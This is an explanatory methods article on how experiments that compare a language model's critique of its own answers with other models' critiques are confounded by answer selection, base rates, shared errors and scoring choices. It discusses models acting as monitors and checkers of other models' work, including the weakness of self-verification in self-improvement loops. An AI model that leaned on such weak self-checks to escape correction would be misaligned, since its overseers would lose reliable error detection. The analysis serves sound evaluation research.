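# Experimental confounds in comparing language models' self-critique with cross-model critique

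## What a comparison of self-critique and cross-critique measures

One common way to catch a language model's mistakes is to have a model look for flaws in its answers. The critic may be the model that wrote the answer (self-critique) or a different one (cross-critique). Researchers who compare the two often report that a model finds fewer flaws in its own answers than in other models' answers. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from authorship, because the two sets of answers usually differ in other ways.

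An arithmetic problem in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows the difficulty. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4.00 a pack, the shop is offering two packs for the price of one, and the buyer has a $2.00 coupon. The question is what each razor costs if she buys two packs. Google's PaLM-2-L counted the price of both packs: 2 × $4 − $2 = $6 for eight razors, or 75 cents each. The right answer is 25 cents, because the two packs together cost $4 and the coupon takes off $2. When Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2-L check its solution, it accounted for the free pack and judged the answer incorrect.

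Suppose that a second model applies the offer but not the coupon and arrives at 50 cents, and that PaLM-2-L also checks this solution and accepts it. The two verdicts would be only weak evidence that PaLM-2-L judges its own solutions more strictly than those of other models, because the solutions contain different mistakes, and an omitted coupon may be harder to notice than a pack charged at full price. Opposite verdicts would be equally weak evidence that it judges its own solutions more leniently.

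The generator is the model that wrote the answer, and the critic is the model that examines it. They are the same model in self-critique and different models in cross-critique. The self-other gap is the difference between a critic's score on its own answers and its score on other models' answers.

A critic that judges answers correct or wrong has two error rates. The false acceptance rate, P(accept | wrong), is the share of wrong answers that it judges correct, and the false rejection rate, P(reject | correct), is the share of correct answers that it judges wrong. Both are necessary, since a critic that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call them the false positive and false negative rates, but those names can mislead. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of data annotation by models that read images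 as well as text, a "true positive" is an error that the critic caught, so a false positive is a correct answer that it rejected.

In other experiments, such as those in *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the critic has to give a corrected answer. The repair rate is then the share of wrong answers that the critic makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

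Interest in the comparison comes largely from two uses of critics, both of which require deciding whether the generator can serve as its own critic. In a self-improvement loop, a model revises its answers, or trains, on its own critiques with little human involvement, so errors that the critic accepts go uncorrected. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a five-round loop on five sets of questions about medical images. Depending on the set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. The other use, which Saunders and colleagues (2022) had in mind, is to help human evaluators by pointing out flaws they might overlook.

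### Critics as rows, generators as columns

Suppose three models, A, B and C, solve a set of problems, and each then examines all the wrong solutions, including its own. The results fit in a square table with a row for each critic, a column for each generator, and self-critique on the diagonal. The false acceptance rates in this table are invented.

| Critic | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers | C's wrong answers |
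|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60%** | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | **60%** | 40% |
| C | 80% | 70% | **70%** |

Is A lenient with its own errors? Along A's row, it accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and on average 35% of the others', a gap of 25 points. Down A's column, the other two critics accept 60% and 80% of the very same answers, an average of 70%, so A is 10 points stricter with its errors than they are. Against the average of all six cells off the diagonal, 53.3%, the gap is about 7 points. The same arithmetic for all three models gives:

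| Model | Gap within its row | Gap within its column | Gap to all cells off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | −10 | +6.7 |
| B | +10 | +5 | +6.7 |
| C | −5 | +35 | +16.7 |
| Average | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The disagreement arises because every rate in the first table is a sum of several effects, starting from 30%. The rate rises by 10 points when B is the critic and by 30 when C is, because they are more lenient with every model's errors. It rises by 20 points when the error is A's and by 10 when it is B's, because those errors look more plausible to every critic. It rises by another 10 points when the critic wrote the error. This last increase is the own-error effect, the extra chance that a critic accepts a wrong answer because it wrote that answer, after allowing for the critic's general leniency and how hard the error is for critics to spot.

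The self-critique effect is 10 points for all three models. A's row makes it look like 25 because A's errors are the hardest to spot, and A's column reverses its sign because A is the strictest critic. The averages are correct only because a complete square table contains every critic and every generator equally often. A study that fills in only one row or one column can't average out these differences. In real data, the effects also may not simply add together.

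Published comparisons include both kinds. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models that process sound judge individual steps in reasoning about audio clips. It compared each critic's score on its own reasoning with its score on other generators' reasoning, which is a comparison along the row. Of the six models that served in both roles, four scored worse on their own reasoning. The gap was widest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two strongest openly available critics in the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may fail in the same ways when it checks reasoning as when it generates it. This may be right, but the six generators also made different mixtures of errors, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately left unbalanced. The two models with the widest gaps were also strong at answering the questions, so their remaining mistakes may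 be hard for any critic to see, like those of A in the invented table.

*ACT as Human* compares different critics on the same model's labels. GPT-4o labelled a set of medical image questions and got 69.85% of them right. Six critics, including GPT-4o, then looked for its errors, with enough human effort available to recheck 30.15% of the labels. GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, the other five critics each found between 149 and 170, with an average of 158, and random selection found 85. The small gap between GPT-4o and the average of the other critics could mean that there is no own-error effect. It is equally consistent with GPT-4o being a better critic than most of the other five but losing that advantage on its own work.

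### Three questions behind one gap

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that research on self-correction was similarly vague. Studies asked whether models can correct their own mistakes without defining what would count as an answer. They split the question into three, each with its own experimental requirements. They argued that correction by a different model can test whether one method ends up with better answers than another, but not whether a model improves its own answers. A self-other gap needs the same treatment, because readers may take it to answer any of three questions.

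One practical use of comparing self-critique with cross-critique is to find out which reviewer catches more errors, so that someone who already uses a generator can choose a critic for it. The answers under review and the reviewing budget must stay the same, but the critic may change in every other respect. If the outside critic catches more errors only because it is the stronger model, that is still a good reason to use it.

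*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested self-critique and cross-critique on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside critic, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill. Song also points out that changing the reviewer changed the system instructions and, in some conditions, the information the reviewer received. These confounds matter little for a practical decision, provided the system in use would have the same instructions. The data still call for some caution because this is a single-author preprint, there is no raw output to check from the same-model sessions, and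 Song excluded one run of doubtful origin.

Lu and colleagues studied the practical question on a larger scale, with 37 models. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a critic accepts minus the generator's accuracy. A system that keeps sampling answers until the critic accepts one would improve by roughly that amount. The gain was smallest in self-critique and largest when the critic and generator came from different model families. However, these are averages along the critic's row. A critic's self-critique figure comes from one generator, and its cross-family figure comes from many, which differ in accuracy and in the kinds of errors they make. The finding is useful as general guidance, but someone choosing a critic for a particular generator needs to compare critics within that generator's column.

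A model critiquing its own output may also share the blind spots that produced it. If the critic solves the problem again and repeats the original mistake, it will find the wrong answer convincing. Jin and colleagues had models solve questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answers, and in 79.0% of cases the new answer matched the earlier error or was compatible with it. To isolate blind spots, an experimenter has to control for the critic's general leniency and the errors' general plausibility, keep the prompt the same, and hide who wrote each answer. Jin and colleagues did all of this with six models, and each was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers. Song's experiment gives little evidence about blind spots because the planted errors were not the generator's own mistakes.

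Different models share mistakes, so other models are not a neutral baseline for measuring one model's blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the wrong answers that both had chosen were marked correct.

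The gap therefore measures how much more similar a critic is to itself than to the particular models it is compared with. Lu and colleagues found that critics accepted more wrong answers as the generator's solutions grew more similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. So the gap could shrink from one generation of models to the next without any model getting better at detecting its own errors.

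The remaining question is whether a critic becomes lenient because it believes it wrote the text. To test this, the experimenter must show the critic the same wrong answer twice and change only the authorship label, the wording or conversation structure that indicates who wrote it. Ordinary self-critique may not involve this belief. PaLM-2-L critiqued its own solution to the razor problem but referred to the author as "the student". This is self-critique by definition, but nothing in it suggests that the critic believed it had written the text. Jin and colleagues hid the generator's identity, so their finding is about blind spots and doesn't show whether believed authorship matters, although a model might recognise its own style without a label.

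### Confounds and parts of the effect

In the razor example, PaLM-2-L's solution and the second model's solution differ in both authorship and the mistake they contain. If one mistake is easier to see, the verdicts will differ even when authorship has no influence. The kind of mistake is then a confound because it varies with authorship and affects the verdicts by itself, so its effect looks like an effect of authorship.

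Statisticians have found "confounder" hard to define. Traditionally, it is a variable that precedes the exposure (here, whatever the experimenter wants to know the effect of), is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among cases with the same exposure. This definition is too broad, since adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) instead define a confounder as a member of some smallest sufficient set, meaning a set of variables that removes confounding when one adjusts for all of them but not when any is left out. Both definitions require a confounder to precede the exposure, and this requirement matters a great deal in critique experiments.

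Whether shared mistakes are a confound depends on the question. In a test of believed authorship, the exposure is the label, and the text already contains the mistake before anyone labels it. In an ordinary comparison, the "own" label always comes with the critic's own kind of mistake, so shared mistakes are a confound that the experimenter has to remove, most simply by using identical text under both labels. In a test of blind spots, the exposure is the fact that this model wrote the answer. That causes the shared mistake, which in turn affects the verdict. An experimenter who matched every pair of answers on the exact mistake would remove the effect being tested, and could find no gap even if the model had blind spots. Shared mistakes are not a confound for the practical question either, because repeating the generator's mistakes makes a reviewer worse.

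Whether the critic's general skill is a confound also depends on the question. Skill is part of what someone choosing a reviewer wants to measure, but it is a confound for someone looking for blind spots by comparing critics down a column. It drops out of a label experiment because the same critic reads the same text both times. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) states the general rule for medicine, which is that researchers have to settle the research question before they choose the quantity to estimate. If researchers list the variables to control for before choosing among the three questions, the list will be wrong for at least one of them.

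## How benchmarks set up the two conditions

Many of the differences between self-critique and cross-critique start with how researchers choose the answers to be critiqued. Two benchmarks that report both conditions differ in this choice. For a 2023 benchmark, researchers at Google collected hundreds of thousands of answers, kept a small and difficult selection, and used answers of that kind in both conditions. For RealCritic, from January 2025, researchers selected the cross-critique answers in advance but had every model write new answers for self-critique.

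### Luo and colleagues' CriticBench

The razor problem comes from CriticBench, the Google benchmark. The models that Luo and colleagues tested are now of historical interest, but they describe the selection in enough detail to show how it affects the two conditions. They took questions from three public datasets. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming tasks, and TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The generators were five sizes of Google's PaLM-2, labelled XXS, XS, S, M and L, plus a version of S with extra training on code. All six had been trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to follow instructions.

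Each generator produced 64 responses to each question, or 100 if it was a programming task. After removing empty or otherwise invalid responses, the researchers had about 780,000. A program marked these by comparing the final number or chosen option with the answer key, or by running the code against unit tests. Unit tests check that code gives the expected output for particular inputs.

Luo and colleagues then cut the pool to about 15,000 by keeping one correct and one incorrect response for each question and generator. To get "convincing wrong answers", they chose the incorrect response from those that reached the generator's most common wrong final answer, because many random errors are too obvious to separate good critics from bad ones. If 50 of 100 responses gave the right answer, 40 gave one wrong answer and 10 gave another, the incorrect response came from the 40. For code, they chose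 from the responses that passed the most unit tests but failed at least one. For arithmetic and TruthfulQA, they also favoured longer responses, arguing that longer reasoning is more often right, which makes a long wrong response more persuasive.

Luo and colleagues next filtered questions by correctness rate, the number of responses with the right answer divided by the number with the most common wrong answer. The razor problem had a rate of 0.93, so PaLM-2-L gave the wrong answer, 75 cents, slightly more often than the right one, 25. They kept arithmetic questions with rates between about 0.35 and 1.41, and TruthfulQA questions with rates between about 0.35 and 2.83. For code they used the ratio of correct to incorrect responses and dropped tasks above 1. They reasoned that a question a model always gets right is too easy to be useful, and one it always gets wrong may be too hard or have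 a faulty answer key. They also left out the two smallest generators' responses, which were very poor, except when analysing self-critique. The finished benchmark has 3,234 responses, exactly half of them correct.

An even split of right and wrong responses keeps the base rate of correct answers from differing between the conditions. If each question contributes one right and one wrong response from the same generator, the base rate is 50% for every generator, and a critic that guesses will score 50% on both its own answers and other models'.

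Each critic read general guidelines, a few worked examples, the question and the response. In all three subjects, the prompts described the response's author as a student, whichever model had written it. The critic wrote an analysis and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Only the verdict counted under this verdict-based scoring, so a critic that rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason still got full credit. Luo and colleagues ran each critic eight times and averaged the results.

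Most critics did badly. On arithmetic and TruthfulQA, every model of medium size or smaller scored close to chance, and PaLM-2-L was the only model without instruction training that did clearly better. On code, even PaLM-2-L scored only 54.14%.

Luo and colleagues had each size of PaLM-2 critique its own answers and those of the other sizes, which covers every pairing of critic and generator. Self-critique improved with size on arithmetic, stayed near 50% at every size on TruthfulQA, and was poor at every size on code. Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually reflects a false belief that persists when the model critiques the answer, whereas an arithmetic mistake is often a slip that a second look can catch.

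Luo and colleagues conclude that self-critique is "especially difficult", but a low self-critique score is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On code, critics struggled with every model's answers. Larger models were generally good at critiquing smaller models' answers, but Luo and colleagues attribute this to smaller models making more obvious errors. PaLM-2-L is therefore probably like model A in the earlier table of invented rates, whose own errors were the hardest to spot. Every generator also came from one family, so the "other" models in this table probably share more of a critic's mistakes than an unrelated model would, which would shrink any gap between self-critique and cross-model critique.

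A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that self-critique was somewhat useful even in 2023. Each model answered every GSM8K question 64 times. When its answers to a question were divided, it discarded those it judged wrong and took the most common of the rest. Compared with taking the most common answer without critique, this raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT, and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. No model checked another's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outside critic would have helped more.

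### What "convincing" wrong answers do to self-critique

Choosing each generator's most frequent wrong answer makes the benchmark harder for all critics, as Luo and colleagues intended. It may make self-critique especially hard, because a model checking its own work is more likely to reach that wrong answer again than any other. Luo and colleagues did not test this inference, but a simple example illustrates it. If a critic solves the question once and accepts an answer only if it matches its own, it will accept its most frequent wrong answer more often than its other wrong answers.

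Suppose two models give these final answers to the same question, with invented frequencies:

| Final answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answer x | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answer y | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answer z | 10% | 10% |

When A is the critic and the experimenter draws its wrong answers at random, four in six will be x, one in six y and one in six z. A reaches x again 40% of the time and the other two 10% of the time each, so on average it accepts 30% of its own wrong answers. The same calculation for B's wrong answers gives 15%, so the self-other gap is 15 points. If the experimenter uses only each model's most frequent wrong answer, A reads x when the answer is its own and y when it is B's. A then accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and 10% of B's, so the gap doubles to 30 points even though neither model has changed.

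The size of this effect depends on how often models prefer the same wrong answer. If B also favoured x, and the two models had identical frequencies, there would be no gap under either method. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong option, which suggests that the distortion is usually smaller than in this example. It is probably smaller still among different sizes of PaLM-2.

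The filter on questions adds to the problem. Let r be the chance that the critic reaches the right answer when it solves the question, and w the chance that it reaches the particular wrong answer in the benchmark. It accepts the right answer with probability r and rejects the wrong one with probability 1 − w, so its accuracy on the pair is

accuracy = ½(r + 1 − w) = ½ + ½(r − w).

In self-critique, the correctness rate is r divided by w, where r is how often the model reaches the right answer and w is how often it reaches the wrong one. When the rate is 1, the simple critic scores exactly 50% on its own answers, however capable it is. A different critic has its own r and w. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time, it scores 85% on the same pair. A researcher might conclude that models can't judge their own work, when the questions had been chosen because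 the generator reached both answers equally often.

This assumes that Luo and colleagues selected each generator's questions by that generator's own correctness rate. Their definition suggests this, since the rate is always calculated for a particular model, but they do not say so explicitly. Three of the four example questions they print have rates outside the stated limits (16 for the one from TruthfulQA), and may come from the pool before filtering.

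The TruthfulQA results fit this account well. The range of rates there extends equally far above and below 1 as a ratio, and self-critique scored near 50% at every model size. Luo and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this account, because a false belief is one reason a model would keep giving the same wrong answer. The arithmetic results fit less well. The range there leans towards questions that the generator more often gets wrong, so the simple critic should have scored somewhat below 50%, yet the larger models judged their own arithmetic better than the smaller ones did. The larger models must have been doing more than solving the question again. On the razor problem, for example, PaLM-2-L rejected 75 cents although it gave that answer more often than the right one.

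So the selection can't fully explain the self-critique results, but it could have lowered them. Anyone with the original 780,000 responses could measure this effect by keeping the same questions, replacing each convincing wrong answer with one drawn at random from the same generator's wrong responses, and checking whether self-critique improved more than cross-critique.

### RealCritic

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic partly in response to methods that score only the critique and ignore its results. RealCritic uses correction-based scoring, in which the critic succeeds if its corrected solution reaches the right answer. A critic that rejects a wrong solution but can't correct it gets no credit, although it would get full credit under Luo and colleagues' method.

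The questions come from eight reasoning datasets. In the self-critique condition, a model solves the questions, then critiques and corrects its own solutions. In the cross-critique condition, all the models receive the same solutions, which Tang and colleagues selected from a pool written by several models. About half of these solutions are correct. Both conditions use the same critique prompt, which presents the text as a student's solution, so a difference between the conditions can't come from telling the critic in only one of them that it wrote the solution.

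Tang and colleagues tested six models, including o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. The conventional models solved questions about as well as o1-mini when they answered directly, but did considerably worse in every critique condition. In self-critique, some conventional models ended up with fewer right answers than they started with, and the same happened when models critiqued and corrected their work over several rounds.

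If accuracy falls after self-critique, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This matters to anyone considering a self-critique step, but it only compares the model's answers before and after critique. It does not show that the model would have done better critiquing another model's answers. Comparing the gains from self-critique and cross-critique does not show this either, because the two sets of solutions start with different shares of right answers. The evidence for an advantage in reasoning models comes from o1-mini alone, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

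The solutions also differ between the two conditions. For each wrong solution in the cross-critique set, Tang and colleagues used the strongest model in the pool that had failed the question. For each right solution, they used the weakest model that had succeeded. This is a sensible way to make the test difficult, because a critic that trusts well-written solutions and doubts clumsy ones will tend to accept the wrong solutions, which come from strong models, and question the right ones, which come from weak models. Self-critique doesn't have this added difficulty, because the same model wrote both the right and the wrong solutions. The selection rule may therefore make cross-critique harder than ordinary solutions would, and could hide a real weakness in self-critique.

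How much harder it gets probably varies from critic to critic. A weak critic will be given many errors made by models more capable than itself. In cross-model critique, a critic stronger than the whole pool will be given only errors made by weaker models, while in self-critique it has to find its own, which are those of the strongest model in the experiment. The same rule could therefore shrink the gap for one model and enlarge it for another.

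The cross-critique set may also contain some self-critique. The pool of models that wrote its solutions overlaps with the models that Tang and colleagues tested as critics, and they describe no step that removes a critic's own solutions before it takes the test. Suppose that a critic repairs 30% of its own wrong solutions and 40% of other models', and that 30% of the wrong solutions in the "cross" set are its own. Its repair rate on that set will be

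0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 40% = 37%,

and a gap of 10 points will look like one of 7. In general, if a share s of the wrong solutions are the critic's own, and they are otherwise like those in the self-critique condition, the measured gap is 1 − s times the real one.

The selection rule makes this overlap uneven. When the strongest model in the pool fails a question and the benchmark needs a wrong solution to it, the rule always picks that model's solution. If that model is also a critic, a large share of the wrong solutions it critiques in the cross-critique condition could be its own. For the weakest model, the overlap would be mostly among right solutions, where it affects the damage rate. Leaving out each critic's own solutions when computing its cross-critique score would fix this without new experiments, if the data record which model wrote each solution.

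Even then, RealCritic, unlike the PaLM-2 table, could not be used to compare a model with other critics of the same work, because only the model that wrote the new solutions critiques them. In terms of the invented table of models A, B and C, RealCritic supplies only the diagonal cells and, for each critic, one average over other models' answers.

### Fixed sets of answers

The alternative is to collect answers once and give them unchanged to every critic. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this in *CriticBench*, which is unrelated to the Google benchmark of the same name. They took 3,825 questions from 15 datasets in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models wrote the answers (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and three sizes each of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna). The researchers marked each answer by matching it against the answer key, had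 GPT-4 mark it as well, and had people settle the disagreements. Of the answers, 51.63% were wrong. They then tested 17 models on these answers, including the eight that wrote them, so some of the results are self-critique.

Their main finding about who should review whom comes from comparing critics on the same generator's answers. Strong critics were better than weak ones overall, and weak models' answers were easier to judge. But some weaker models came close to or even beat a stronger model's score on the stronger model's own answers. This is more suggestive than a gap along a row, because both critics examined the same errors and a difference in general ability would usually favour the stronger model.

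The scoring makes the result harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of rejected answers that really are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. It has a weakness when about half the answers are wrong. A critic that rejects everything would catch every error and be right 51.63% of the time, for an F1 score of

2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 68.1%.

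With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.04%, but every other model, including two trained as critics, scored below 68.1%. A weaker critic can therefore beat a stronger model's self-critique partly by rejecting answers more readily. Without the false acceptance and false rejection rates, it is hard to know whether the weaker critic was any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

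A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a critic rejects answers. Vicuna-13B judged 22.04% of answers to be wrong when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when it also asked for an analysis. A study that used one of these prompts for self-critique and the other for cross-critique could find a large gap even if authorship had no effect. Lin and colleagues avoided this by using the same instructions for every answer, although both prompts told the critic to review "your previous answer" even when another model had written it. Their comparison of critics mainly used a different prompt, which included worked examples and referred neutrally to "the above answer".

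Each question in the answer set also appears to have an answer from only one model. The set contains 164 answers from HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and the other datasets that Lin and colleagues used in full show the same pattern. If a critic does better on GPT-4's answers than on its own, the questions GPT-4 answered may have been easier. Comparing critics on one generator's answers avoids this problem but leaves a small sample. If the eight generators contributed equally, each supplied about 480 answers, and only about 120 of GPT-4's would be wrong, since it got roughly three-quarters of the questions right. A difference of a few points between two critics of GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

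*CriticEval* (2024) also uses a fixed set of answers. It covers several kinds of critique, including giving written feedback on an answer, correcting it, comparing two answers, and critiquing other feedback. Tang and colleagues classify it as a test of cross-critique only, so it can be used to rank critics but not to measure the gap between self-critique and cross-critique.

When all critics read the same fixed set of answers, differences in their scores can't come from one critic reading easier answers or a set with fewer mistakes. But only the models that wrote the answers can be tested on their own work, so a model released later can take the test only as an outside critic. To add it to the self-critique condition, researchers have to collect its answers to the same questions and give them to the earlier critics as well. Otherwise, the new model will be the only critic that has read its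 own mistakes.

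## Different error rates in the two conditions

When a strong model reviews its own answers to easy questions, most of those answers are right, whereas about half the solutions in RealCritic's cross-critique condition are wrong. In self-critique, the model therefore has fewer errors to fix and more right answers that it could make wrong. This can produce a large gap between the two conditions even if the model handles both sets of answers equally well.

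### The change in accuracy after critique

Let p be the share of answers that are right before critique, so the base rate of errors is 1 − p. Let r be the repair rate and d the damage rate. Critique turns a share (1 − p)r of all answers from wrong to right, and a share pd from right to wrong, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd.

Suppose a critic repairs 70% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 5 = 32.5 points. If 94.3% are right, the same critic, with the same repair and damage rates, lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points, because 0.057 × 70 is slightly less than 0.943 × 5.

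These invented rates give a gap of 33.2 points between cross-critique and self-critique, which is close to a published result. In RealCritic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct correctly answered 94.3% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy rose by 34.8 points in cross-critique and fell by 1.9 points in self-critique, a gap of 36.7 points. The formula gives both of these changes exactly if the repair rate is 76.2% and the damage rate is 6.6% in both conditions, and if exactly half the cross-critique solutions were right.

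That doesn't show that Qwen's rates were equal. With two results and two unknown rates, some pair of rates will often fit. The change in accuracy under self-critique fits just as well with a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 3.8%, in which case Qwen would repair its own errors at less than half the rate it repairs other models' errors.

The repair and damage rates could be compared across the two conditions, but published figures for answers that went from incorrect to correct, or the reverse, aren't always these rates. Some are shares of all answers, and others are shares of the answers that started out wrong or right. If they are shares of all answers, subtracting one from the other gives the change in accuracy. In Qwen's self-critique on ARC, 5.7% of the initial answers were wrong, so the incorrect-to-correct figure could then be at most 5.7%. Dividing it by 0.057 would give the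 repair rate, and dividing the correct-to-incorrect figure by 0.943 would give the damage rate.

Factors that have little to do with reasoning can also lower starting accuracy. In RealCritic, o1-mini started at 68.1% on ARC and 20.1% on College Math, a set of university mathematics questions. The ARC score is 26 points below Qwen's, which is odd for a model built to reason at length. Some responses may have hit a length limit or given the final answer in a form the marking program didn't recognise. Self-critique might then have "repaired" them just by writing the answer out properly. A control could test this by having the model restate its final answer without reviewing it, so that any improvement would come from formatting. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding outputs that lacked a final answer in the required box, although this also removes the questions on which a model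 tends not to finish.

### Comparing models at the same starting accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same relation for self-correction and measured both rates in eleven models. They had each model answer a question and then asked it again. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, Llama3-8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1% and Llama3-70B only from 90.7% to 92.7%. The larger model gained less because it had fewer errors to correct, even though it did better on both rates. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers, against 44.9% for the smaller model, and changed 2.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, against 8.3%.

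Given both rates, the formula shows how much each model's accuracy would have changed from any starting accuracy. The next table shows these changes for the two Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its actual accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

| Starting accuracy | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
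|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +18.3 | +22.7 | +10.4 |
| 71.0% | +7.1 | +12.0 | +4.7 |
| 93.6% | −4.9 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

Llama3-70B ranks first in every row. The smaller Llama ranks second up to a starting accuracy of about 80% and third above that, where the extra right answers it changes, compared with the remaining model, outnumber the extra wrong answers it fixes. So even when all the models are compared at the same starting accuracy, the ranking can depend on which accuracy the researcher picks. For a practical decision, it should be the accuracy of the generator that the critic will review.

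These calculations assume that the rates stay the same when the mix of answers changes. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) makes a similar assumption about repeated rounds of self-correction and reports data supporting it. With constant rates, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d), the level at which repairs and damage cancel out. For GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K this level is 88.2%, below its starting accuracy, which is why asking again lowered its accuracy. But even if the rates stay constant while a model repeatedly corrects its own answers, they may be different for another model's answers, so the table is only a rough guide.

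Yang and colleagues also propose a single score meant to remove the influence of starting accuracy, p. It rescales final accuracy so that p² becomes 0 and 2p − p² becomes 1. A model scores 1 if it keeps all its right answers and corrects a share p of its wrong ones, the same share of questions it got right at first. This is a reasonable ceiling for self-correction, but in cross-critique the critic may be far better than the generator. Qwen's cross-critique result on ARC, a rise from about 50% to about 85%, would score roughly 1.2. The score therefore can't be used to compare the two conditions.

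### Scores that change with the base rate

Verdict-based scoring has the same problem. Suppose a critic rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, regardless of which model wrote them. It reviews 1,000 answers by other models, of which 500 are wrong, and 1,000 of its own, of which 50 are wrong. It rejects 350 wrong answers and 50 right ones by the other models, and 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones of its own.

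| Measure | Other models' answers (50% wrong) | Own answers (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Precision of rejections | 87.5% | 26.9% |
| F1 for finding wrong answers | 77.8% | 38.9% |
| F1 for finding right answers | 81.8% | 94.0% |

Precision here is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. It falls sharply in the second column because there are so many right answers to reject by mistake. Accuracy rises because most of the answers are now right, and this critic judges right answers better than wrong ones. A researcher who reported accuracy would conclude that the critic judges its own work better than other models' work, while one who reported F1 for finding errors would conclude that it judges its own work far worse. Using F1 for finding right answers instead would make the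 critic appear better on its own work again.

Verifier gain, the measure that Lu and colleagues used, also depends on the base rate. If a is the false acceptance rate and f the false rejection rate, their definition can be rewritten as

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(1 − a − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a].

The critic in the table would have a gain of 25.0 points on the other models' answers and 3.3 on its own answers. No critic can gain more than the generator's error rate, which would be 5 points when the critic reviews its own answers. This limit makes sense for predicting how much a system will improve, and in tests on 144 pairs of models the gain did predict the actual improvement. But as a measure of judgement, the gain puts strong models at a disadvantage in self-critique, where they review a strong generator, and helps them in cross-critique, where the average includes weaker generators.

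The low gains from self-critique could therefore be partly a base-rate effect. But Lu and colleagues also report false acceptance rates, which don't depend on the base rate. Critics that were better at solving problems tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of other model families' wrong answers. A shortage of errors can't explain this pattern, though the difficulty of spotting the remaining errors might.

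### Balanced accuracy

A common remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects and the share of right answers that it accepts:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (a + f)/2.

The critic in the table scores 80% on this measure in both conditions. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%, whatever the base rate. For this reason, Jin and colleagues made it their main measure for comparing methods of checking medical answers.

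*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a model to judge other models' responses. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scored higher on accuracy and F1, but A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. A would also have scored higher on ordinary accuracy if the set had contained equal numbers of violating and acceptable responses.

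Their reason for preferring A applies only to comparing models. If two models differ by 10 points in how often they break the rule, a judge measures on average a difference of 10 × (1 − a − f) points, so the judge with the higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference. In a simulation with randomly drawn judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Someone who has to follow up every flagged response might still prefer B, because A catches 16 more violations but also raises 64 more false alarms.

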